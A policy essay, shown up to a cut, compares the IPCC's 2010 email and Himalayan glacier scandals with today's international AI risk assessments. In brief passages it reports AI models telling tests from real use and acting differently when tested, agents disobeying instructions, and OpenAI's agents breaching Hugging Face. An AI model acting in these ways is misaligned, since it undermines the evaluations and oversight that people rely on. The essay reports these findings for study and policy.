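# What the IPCC's credibility crises teach international assessments of AI risk

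## What went wrong at the IPCC in 2009 and 2010?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. In an assessment, experts judge what existing research shows and report it to decision-makers. In 2007 the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president. Within three years it was in serious trouble, first over climate scientists' private emails that appeared on the internet, and then over a false claim about Himalayan glaciers in one of its reports. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now assess AI for governments, and they could run into the same kinds of trouble.

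### Who writes the reports

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC. Climate scientists were already publishing plenty of research, but according to *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), there was no established forum for reviewing it and making sure that governments considered it together.

The IPCC is a panel of governments, with 194 members in 2010, and does no research of its own. Government delegates meet about once a year, agree on what the next report will cover, nominate authors and elect the scientists who lead the work. More than a thousand volunteers do the writing, in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and ways of adapting to them, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting it.

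*Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council's outside review of IPCC procedures after the two scandals, gives the fullest description of how a chapter is written. Lead authors write a first draft, outside experts comment on it, and the authors revise it. Governments and the same experts then comment on the second draft. Each chapter also has two or more review editors, separate from the authors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments, but the lead authors have the last word on the text. Finally, government delegates negotiate the wording of the short Summary for Policymakers line by line and accept the full report as a whole.

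The report at issue is the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, which consists of one volume from each working group and a synthesis. Reviewers sent in some 90,000 comments on the drafts, and the Working Group II volume alone runs to 938 pages. Authors were supposed to rely mainly on peer-reviewed journals, but the rules also allowed grey literature, meaning sources published outside such journals, such as company reports, working papers and campaign publications. Authors had to check the quality of each such source first and mark it in the reference list as not peer-reviewed. Working Groups II and III relied on grey literature more heavily than Working Group I did, because much of what is known about, for example, the vulnerability of a particular farming region is in agency reports. But when the InterAcademy Council searched the 2007 volumes, it found few sources with the required mark.

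### The emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone posted online more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit maintains one of the main records of global temperature, and many of the correspondents had contributed to IPCC reports. O'Reilly and colleagues blame hackers opposed to climate science. The InterAcademy Council more cautiously called it an "unauthorized release", and the British police later closed their investigation without naming a culprit.

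Most of the damage came from a few phrases in the emails. In 1999 Phil Jones, who went on to direct the unit, had written that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Mike is Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had published in *Nature*. The "trick" was a way of joining thermometer data to a tree-ring curve on a graph, and the decline was in certain tree-ring data, which stop tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. Critics took the email as a confession that scientists were covering up a fall in temperatures. Two later emails got less attention but were harder to explain away, because they concerned the IPCC directly. In 2004 Jones wrote that he would keep two papers he thought poor out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is". In 2008 he asked Mann to delete correspondence about the Fourth Assessment Report.

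Three British inquiries reported in 2010: the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh in April, and an independent review under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, in July. None found that the scientists had fabricated or manipulated their data. Russell's team said it did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty and had found nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But it criticised their lack of openness. It judged one graph, which Jones had prepared for a World Meteorological Organization publication, to be misleading because he had not made clear how he had joined the data. It also found that the scientists and the university had been unhelpful and defensive when outsiders asked for information, including under the UK's freedom of information law. The House of Commons committee also criticised the university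 for how it handled these requests.

### The glacier date

The error in the IPCC's own report became widely known only weeks later. The Working Group II chapter on Asia (IPCC, 2007) said that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else and that, at the current rate of warming, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence said that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited only one source for these claims, a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

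Connor (2010), in *A distraction of Himalayan proportions*, traced the claim to a story in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth* in April 1999. (A later *Down To Earth* article, *Melting into oblivion*, dates the issue to 30 April.) The magazine quoted Syed Hasnain, a glaciologist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, as saying that the glaciers would be gone by 2035 if the present rate continued. Fred Pearce, a British environment journalist, saw the story, contacted Hasnain and wrote his own version for *New Scientist*. EU Referendum's *outbreak of reticence* (2010), a post on a blog hostile to the IPCC, reproduces Pearce's text and dates it to 5 June 1999. It is unclear whether Pearce interviewed Hasnain by email, as he later wrote in *Debate heats up over IPCC melting glaciers claim* (2010), or by telephone, as he says in a newspaper report that the Global Policy Forum reposted.

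Pearce had wrongly presented the date as a finding of Hasnain's four-year study for the International Commission on Snow and Ice. The glaciologist Graham Cogley and three co-signatories reported in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a 2010 letter to *Science*, that Hasnain's unpublished study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance and did not compare Himalayan rates of retreat with rates elsewhere. Hasnain never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal, and by January 2010 he was calling it "speculative".

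WWF then took the date from *New Scientist* for its 2005 report and credited it to the commission, which made an offhand remark look like the finding of a scientific body. Two years later the date appeared in an IPCC volume. The claim had also become broader and more certain. Pearce had written that glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas "could" disappear, while the IPCC volume referred to Himalayan glaciers in general and called the likelihood of their disappearing "very high". Other chapters of the same report used "very likely" in a defined sense, for a probability above 90 per cent.

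The sentence about area had a separate history. According to Connor, *Down To Earth* had also quoted the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but very inaccurately. Kotlyakov's figures, from a 1996 publication, were for all glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350, which someone had changed to 2035 by rearranging the digits. The IPCC's wording is so close to the magazine's that Connor thought it came from there, despite its citation.

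Doubting these claims took little expertise. Cogley put the area of the Himalayan glaciers at about 33,000 square kilometres, far below the 500,000 from which they were projected to shrink. The IPCC's own text gave the area as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, one paragraph before the mistake. Cogley calculated that, to vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice after 1999 about 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999. A table beside the text gave the Pindari glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year, but 2,840 metres over the 121 years from 1845 to 1966 comes to about 23 metres a year. The wrong figure came from dividing by 21 instead of 121, an error Connor credits John Nielsen-Gammon of Texas A&M University with spotting.

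### What the reviewers asked

The IPCC had kept every review comment and the authors' replies, so the InterAcademy Council could check how the false statement got past two rounds of review. Six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticized it. The second draft drew twelve expert comments, two of which were relevant to the false statement.

David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, noticed that the paragraph had the glaciers disappearing by 2035 in one sentence and still covering 100,000 square kilometres in the next. The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the statement held for the large Karakoram glaciers in the west of the region, and pointed the authors to research suggesting that those glaciers were growing. The authors wrote that they had been unable to get hold of the references and would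 consider them for the final version, but they changed nothing. A member of the IPCC's own support staff complained that the whole section had only one reference, and the authors said they had added more. Connor reports that the authors added the WWF citation only after reviewers had questioned the claim, which would mean that they responded to a doubt about the evidence by finding something to cite.

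Neither Saltz nor Fowler asked where the year 2035 came from. The government of India came closer in its comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers, where it called the glacier passage a "very drastic conclusion" that needed a supporting reference or should be deleted. The authors cut that part of the summary heavily, and the final version does not include the 2035 claim. But nobody applied the objection to the chapter, so the claim stayed in the full report after it had been dropped from the summary, which governments negotiate line by line.

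The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering thoughtful comments carefully, and the review editors for not making them do so. It also faulted the lead authors for not checking their grey literature enough. Workload partly explains these failures but does not excuse them. The Asia chapter alone received more than 1,500 comments over the two drafts.

There may have been one more warning. RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, says the Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser first discovered the error. Kaser had worked on the glacier chapter in Working Group I's volume on physical science, which is sound and contains no such date. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a critic's blog, relays a Daily Mail report in which Kaser says he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, some months before publication and urged him to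 withdraw the claim. Lal denied ever receiving the letter. Whoever is right, the IPCC had the specialists it needed in another working group, and the Asia authors did not use their work.

### From "arrogance" to regret

The claim stayed in the published report for more than two years. In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a discussion paper by V. K. Raina, a senior Indian glaciologist, who found no evidence that climate change had caused "abnormal" shrinking of the Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, accused the ministry of "arrogance" (Randeep Ramesh, *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report*, 2009) and dismissed Raina's paper as "voodoo science" (Outlook India, *Frost Bites*).

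Raina was right to reject the 2035 date, though Cogley and his co-signatories thought the date no more mistaken than his own suggestion that the glaciers might be responding to the climate of as long as 15,000 years ago. Pachauri, who had been repeating the 2035 claim himself, was defending a sentence that his own experts could have told him was wrong.

Cogley meanwhile traced the date to *New Scientist* and alerted Pearce, whose January 2010 article helped turn a dispute among specialists into a news story. According to the Global Policy Forum page, Lal first offered to recommend removing the claim from future assessments if Hasnain officially disowned it. This was an odd place to put the burden of proof, since the IPCC's rules required authors to check a source before using it.

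On 20 January 2010, the day *Science* put Cogley's letter online, the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs issued a one-page statement (IPCC, 2010). They conceded that the paragraph rested on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the required standards of evidence, and they expressed regret. The retraction was guarded. It did not mention the year 2035, call the claim false or give a better estimate, and its opening paragraphs defended the broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster over the century. Doyle (2010), in *Himalayan glacier melt overstated*, told newspaper readers more directly that the IPCC had exaggerated how quickly the glaciers were melting.

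RealClimate argued that fixing the mistake amounted to deleting two sentences on page 493. That understates the problem a little, because part of the paragraph also appeared in the volume's technical summary, and the IPCC has since published corrections to several other errors in the same short section, including the Pindari figure. Still, the scientists who exposed the error did not think it discredited the rest of the report. Jeffrey Kargel, one of Cogley's co-signatories, told Connor that the report on impacts was otherwise "very solid and very accurate", and that most Himalayan glaciers were retreating.

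### Two different kinds of failure

The two stories were different in kind, but they broke within about ten weeks of each other, and the press and the public tended to run them together. The emails exposed the conduct of scientists, who had been rude about their critics, talked of shutting out papers they disliked and resisted requests for their data. None of this made a published finding false, so an inquiry could clear the science and still leave the behaviour looking bad, which is roughly what happened.

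The glacier case was the reverse. Nobody has shown that the authors meant to deceive, and Kargel complained that the nickname "glaciergate" suggested a conspiracy where there was none. But the claim was wrong, and it appeared in a finished IPCC assessment because people had not followed existing rules. Explaining the context could not make it right. Of the two failures, this one is more useful to anyone who runs an assessment, because the claim's path from the magazine to the printed page shows where someone could have stopped it.

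Opponents of climate policy could treat the emails and the error as one scandal. The emails had primed people to suspect the scientists. Then an actual error came to light, and the IPCC's chairman was on record mocking those who had doubted the claim. Opinion polls in Britain and the United States showed confidence in climate science slipping.

### The outside review

On 10 March 2010 Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, and Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of how the IPCC works. National science academies had set up the council to give advice on global problems. Pachauri thus helped commission the review while his own handling of the affair was under criticism. The council appointed a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The committee took evidence from more than 400 people,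 including both critics and defenders of the IPCC. It had only about four months, because governments were to discuss its report at an IPCC meeting in South Korea that October. It reported on 30 August 2010.

Shapiro's InterAcademy Council committee reviewed only the IPCC's procedures: governance and management, choice of authors, use of grey literature, handling of dissenting views, peer review, description of uncertainty, correction of errors, communications, and transparency. It did not examine climate science or whether the IPCC had represented it correctly. Other bodies had looked at that, including the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which found problems in the Working Group II volume but concluded that they left the IPCC's key findings intact.

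## Who assesses AI risk for governments, and how?

The IPCC was more than twenty years old when its crisis came. The two bodies that assess AI for governments are much younger. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) came out in January 2025, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) first met in March 2026. Governments created both and help choose the experts, but unlike the IPCC's member governments, they do not approve what the experts write.

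### The Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the leaders attending asked for a body of evidence to inform decisions about general-purpose AI. These are systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the resulting report. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

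More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though most of them advised rather than wrote. A team of just over 30 wrote it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries that each nominated a member, plus the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The 29 include China but not the United States. Panel members comment on a draft, as do outside specialists, companies and campaign groups, but the panel gives "technical feedback only". The writing team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

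The secretariat is less international than the list of advisers. Nine of its fourteen named staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the other five work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the published text. No treaty or UN resolution mandates the Safety Report, so its future probably depends a good deal on whether British ministers still want it.

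The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the project's procedures, commits the project to openness of process, transparency, a diverse range of expertise and evaluation based on evidence. The writers should say where and why experts disagree, describe the debate objectively and work towards consensus. If differences remain, dissenting views "can be noted", which seems to leave much to the chair's judgement. The 2026 team had members who disagree about a great deal. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who argues that AI is a normal technology and will change society slowly.

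Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, said they publish short Key Updates between editions because the subject moves faster than a yearly report can follow. There have been two. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025), dated 15 October 2025, covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The department's *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The full 2026 edition came out less than three months later.

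The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers fewer risks than the 2025 edition, which also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio's team limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN was setting up a panel with a wider remit.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a firmer legal footing, because the UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025). Like the IPCC, the 40-member panel is to synthesise and analyse existing research, in this case on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, rather than do its own. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, meaning the report can inform a choice between policies but not recommend one. It can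 also issue thematic briefs, which are short reports on a single issue, whenever its members see a need. Members present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that the same resolution set up.

The resolution confines the UN Panel to non-military AI, and the members have read this strictly. Their first report left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technologies. The UN Panel therefore gives governments no assessment of some of the uses of AI that worry people most.

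Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in an open call in the autumn of 2025. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, picked 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026. South Centre (2026), a think tank run by developing countries, reports that the vote was 117 to two, with two abstentions. The General Assembly had adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus less than six months earlier.

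No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, and most of the others are the only members from their countries, which include Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. There are 19 women and 21 men. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who therefore leads both assessments, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

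The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The secretariat supports the Panel's members, and the UN states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and on content they answered to the Panel, not to the UN.

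The General Assembly limited funding by telling the Secretary-General to provide the secretariat "within existing resources". It also invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The first donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. The secretariat wrote that the members could not have done their job without these donors.

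The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. The members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report is 58 pages long, a small fraction of the length of the IPCC volume with the glacier error. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

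Thematic briefs have begun to fill the gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first on 21 September, about a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in the UN Innovation Network's online library dated 20 November 2026, summarises a later one. In it, the Panel's members found that a country does not need to develop its own frontier models to benefit from AI, and that tools designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. They also warned that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get round the safety protections more easily in some of these languages. Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs that the Panel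 listed in July, so the members are evidently willing to change their plans.

### What the two reports conclude

The 2026 Safety Report concludes that general-purpose AI is improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. There was also growing evidence of harm, including from the use of AI in cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had become harder because models more often distinguished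 tests from real use. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most such measures remained voluntary. According to the report, progress between then and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

The UN Panel's members agree that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, but they give much more space to who gains and who loses. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the global South lags far behind the North. By the estimates they cite, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. They credit AI with benefits such as earlier detection of breast cancer and the prediction of more than 200 million protein structures. The harms they describe include sexual deepfakes, a gradual erosion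 of trust in information, and chatbots whose flattery researchers have linked to severe mental health incidents, some fatal. They see no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. They say nobody yet knows whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to jobs, or how much it helps someone who wants to start a pandemic.

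Both groups describe the same "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may settle on the wrong measures, and one that waits for good evidence may act too late. But the groups did not reach this conclusion independently. Besides Bengio, UN Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the Preliminary Report cites the Safety Report on this point. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that an error in one assessment could easily pass into the other, as the 2035 glacier date passed from one publication to the next.

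### Three sets of rules

The table sets the two AI bodies beside the IPCC.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | Governments nominate most candidates; the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them | The UK government commissioned the chair, who leads an independent writing team | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
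| Who has the last word on the text? | Lead authors on the chapters; governments, with the authors present, on the summary | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| Do governments approve the summary line by line? | Yes | No | No |
| How long is the cycle? | Five to seven years | About a year, with Key Updates in 2025 | A year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Who pays? | Mainly governments, through voluntary contributions; authors are unpaid | The UK government supplies most of the secretariat, and Mila the rest | The UN, from existing resources, plus voluntary donors |

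Line-by-line approval is the most unusual of the IPCC's rules. When a working group finishes its volume, government delegates meet the lead authors for several days and go through the draft Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. The delegates decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until somebody finds wording it will accept. The lead authors check that the new wording still matches the chapters.

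This approval process is slow, and it lets a government that dislikes a finding try to make it vaguer. But it also makes governments partly responsible for the findings, so a delegation that has agreed to a sentence about warming cannot easily call it false at the next round of climate talks.

### Writing without government approval

Because governments do not have to approve the AI reports line by line, the reports can be published faster and their writers keep control of the text. The UN Panel could hardly have published a report within four months of its first meeting if delegates from every UN member state had had to agree on each sentence of the summary, and such a rule would make a thematic brief on a recent incident almost impossible. Control of the text may matter more for AI than it did for climate, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading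 general-purpose models. Under a consensus rule, the US and Chinese governments, which have the most at stake, could each block any sentence they disliked.

These assessments do not commit governments to their findings. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise states that its report represents neither the UN's views nor any government's, and that no member has to endorse every point. These statements protect the authors' independence, but they also mean that a minister can publicly welcome either report and then ignore it without contradicting anything the government has signed.

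In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it an "essential tool" and mentioned none of its findings about risk. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, went further in his foreword and wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature. But a foreword is one politician's opinion, and it commits a government to much less than an agreed summary does. The General Assembly's vote of February 2026 didn't commit governments to any findings, because the 117 states in favour approved a list of people months before those people had written anything.

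Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A body that fails to balance these needs, he writes, loses its authority. The IPCC balanced them by letting scientists control the chapters and share control of the summary with governments. The AI bodies have given scientists control of the whole text, so they have to win political support in some other way.

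The glacier affair offers only weak support for the idea that government approval also catches mistakes. India raised its objection to the draft summary, perhaps because governments read most carefully what they will have to put their names to, but governments then accepted the full volume with the 2035 date still in it. Their approval made the summary harder to disown without making the chapters more accurate.

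Governments have other ways to influence the AI bodies. They nominate the Safety Report's advisers, and they appoint the UN Panel's members and provide most of its money. Resolution 79/325 lets the General Assembly decide in 2027 whether the UN Panel's terms of reference should continue, when the present members will be about halfway through their three-year terms. Although governments cannot change the text of the Panel's reports, they can vote against continuing the Panel, and its members will know this as they write their next report.

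The resolution leaves room for governments to endorse the UN Panel's findings after publication. The General Assembly can question the Panel's co-chairs and give its views on their work up to twice a year. The government representatives chairing the 2027 Dialogue must also hold consultations among states to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. If those consultations draw on the Panel's findings, governments could endorse some of them in a separate document, without changing the experts' text. They are not required to, however, and the common understandings may be about policy and hardly mention the science.

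## How far does the comparison with climate science hold?

People were calling for an "IPCC for AI" before either AI body existed. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and named the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the panel that studies ozone depletion as possible models. That October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman took up the idea in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, so the call came partly from inside the industry.

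The IPCC was the obvious model for international assessments of AI risk. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) found that people designing new panels on biodiversity, chemicals and drug-resistant infections have all looked to it. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the science, which they used as the basis for negotiating the 1992 UN climate convention.

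### What the two fields have in common

The best argument for copying the IPCC is that rival states need to agree on some facts before they can bargain. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's account of what AI can do. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that a shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation on any of them.

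Governments also face the evidence dilemma in both fields. A government that taxes carbon or restricts an AI model accepts immediate drawbacks for a benefit it can't yet measure.

The two fields share some critics. After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which attacks the IPCC as too gloomy and opposes an AI version on the same grounds. The AI bodies therefore face opponents with decades of experience criticizing climate assessments.

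These similarities are mostly political. The evidence is another matter, and there the comparison is weaker.

### No settled core

Scientists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can test their climate models against long public records of temperature. AI risk has nothing equivalent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which followed a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify catastrophic risks from AI. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Nobody can show that such a model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

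Borrowing methods from other industries only partly helps. Since the 1970s nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a serious accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. They can do this because they know roughly how a reactor can fail. Nobody can list in the same way how a general-purpose AI system might fail when millions of people use it for different things. Several of the workshop's participants therefore thought that current estimates may be lower bounds, which are useful for comparing safeguards but can't show that a system is safe.

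Even the measurements are less reliable than in climate science. AI models can tell tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, whereas a glacier melts at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that models may also have memorised the answers to public tests during training. The effects of AI also vary with local institutions. The Panel's members cite American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs or wages.

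AI risk is closer to some parts of climate science than to others. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers appeared in Working Group II's volume, where the evidence was patchier than in Working Group I's volume on the physics. Most evidence on AI risk is far more like Working Group II's, so the IPCC's lessons about checking sources and stating uncertainty are more pressing for AI.

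AI assessors can't defend themselves after a mistake as easily as the IPCC could. In 2010 the IPCC's supporters correctly said that an error about Himalayan glaciers left the key findings about warming intact. A body assessing AI has fewer secure findings to rely on.

Climate science does offer one method worth copying. Researchers build many models independently and compare the results, and Jackson and colleagues recommend the same for AI risk. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as more effective, which may be all a minister needs to know. But matching rankings are weak evidence if both models rely on guesses from the same few experts.

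### Evidence in company hands

Governments and universities run most of the world's weather stations and climate satellites, whereas international assessments of AI depend largely on evidence controlled by the companies that build it. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

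The IPCC's lesson about releasing data is less pressing for AI assessments. Scientists at the University of East Anglia were criticised for refusing to release data they had, whereas AI assessors will often have no such data because the companies never gave it to them. Assessors still need to show how they reached their judgements. Whether they should cite company reports at all is a separate question.

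Conflicts of interest are more pressing for AI assessments than they were for the IPCC. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four UN Panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations University (2025) advises scientific panels to draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when so many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that make them.

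The IPCC's history offers little guidance on obtaining confidential information from companies, and aviation may be a better model. Jackson and colleagues point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Pouget and colleagues likewise suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from AI companies, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. This would help the assessors only if companies had a reason to take part, such as a legal duty to report or protection from liability for reporting.

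### Findings that go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March. In September, it reported a best comparable score of 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The UN Panel's Preliminary Report came out between those dates, and its chart of test scores stops in the spring.

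Scores on other tests have risen almost as fast. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. An AI report produced at the IPCC's pace would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

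New kinds of harm also appear quickly. At a public discussion in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that a year earlier nobody could have imagined AI's psychological effects on users, and that he expected more surprises (transcribed in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

The glacier claim was wrong when the IPCC published it, whereas the AI bodies will more often have to deal with claims that were correct when published and have since become wrong. The scandals of 2010 give little guidance on that. But the need to work quickly makes the IPCC's lesson about careful review more pressing, because hurried authors have less time to notice a bad number. It also rules out the IPCC's two long rounds of review comments. Oweke notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, although the briefs are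 likely to deal with the newest and least certain evidence.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a practical alternative for risk models, which would also suit written assessments. The people who maintain a model would list its assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. They would revise the model when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Keeping such a list might have exposed the glacier error, because somebody would have had to record the source of the 2035 date.

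Test scores can be out of date within weeks, while the finding that companies design most of their own safety tests will probably hold for longer. Governments also can't infer from a jump in a puzzle score how much more dangerous AI has become, because most tests measure performance under controlled conditions, whereas the risk depends on what people do with a system and how well others defend themselves.

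### Critics on two sides

Some critics of the AI assessments think they exaggerate the danger, while others think they focus on the wrong sources of it. Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel recorded a dissent in 2024, calling the interim edition's general tone "excessively negative". Tech Policy Press' *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. Some contributors to the assessments also want a broader view. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Safety Report, argued in the February discussion for more attention to manipulation, loss of autonomy and damage to social cohesion.

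The IPCC has also had critics on both sides. The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls its reports too pessimistic, while Jackson and colleagues say they have historically understated the pace of climate change. Both sides are arguing about how much the climate will change and how bad it will be, whereas critics of the AI reports disagree about which harms an assessment should cover. Wording a claim about engineered pandemics more cautiously will not satisfy a critic who wanted a chapter on deepfakes.

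For this reason, the IPCC's lesson about dissent is more pressing for AI, and the AI bodies must apply it more widely. Authors need to explain why they chose their subjects as well as how they reached their findings. No choice will please everyone. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow report on advanced AI to frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. They expected a broad report to move slowly and to draw complaints from other countries that it had diluted the risks.

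### The proposal to divide the work

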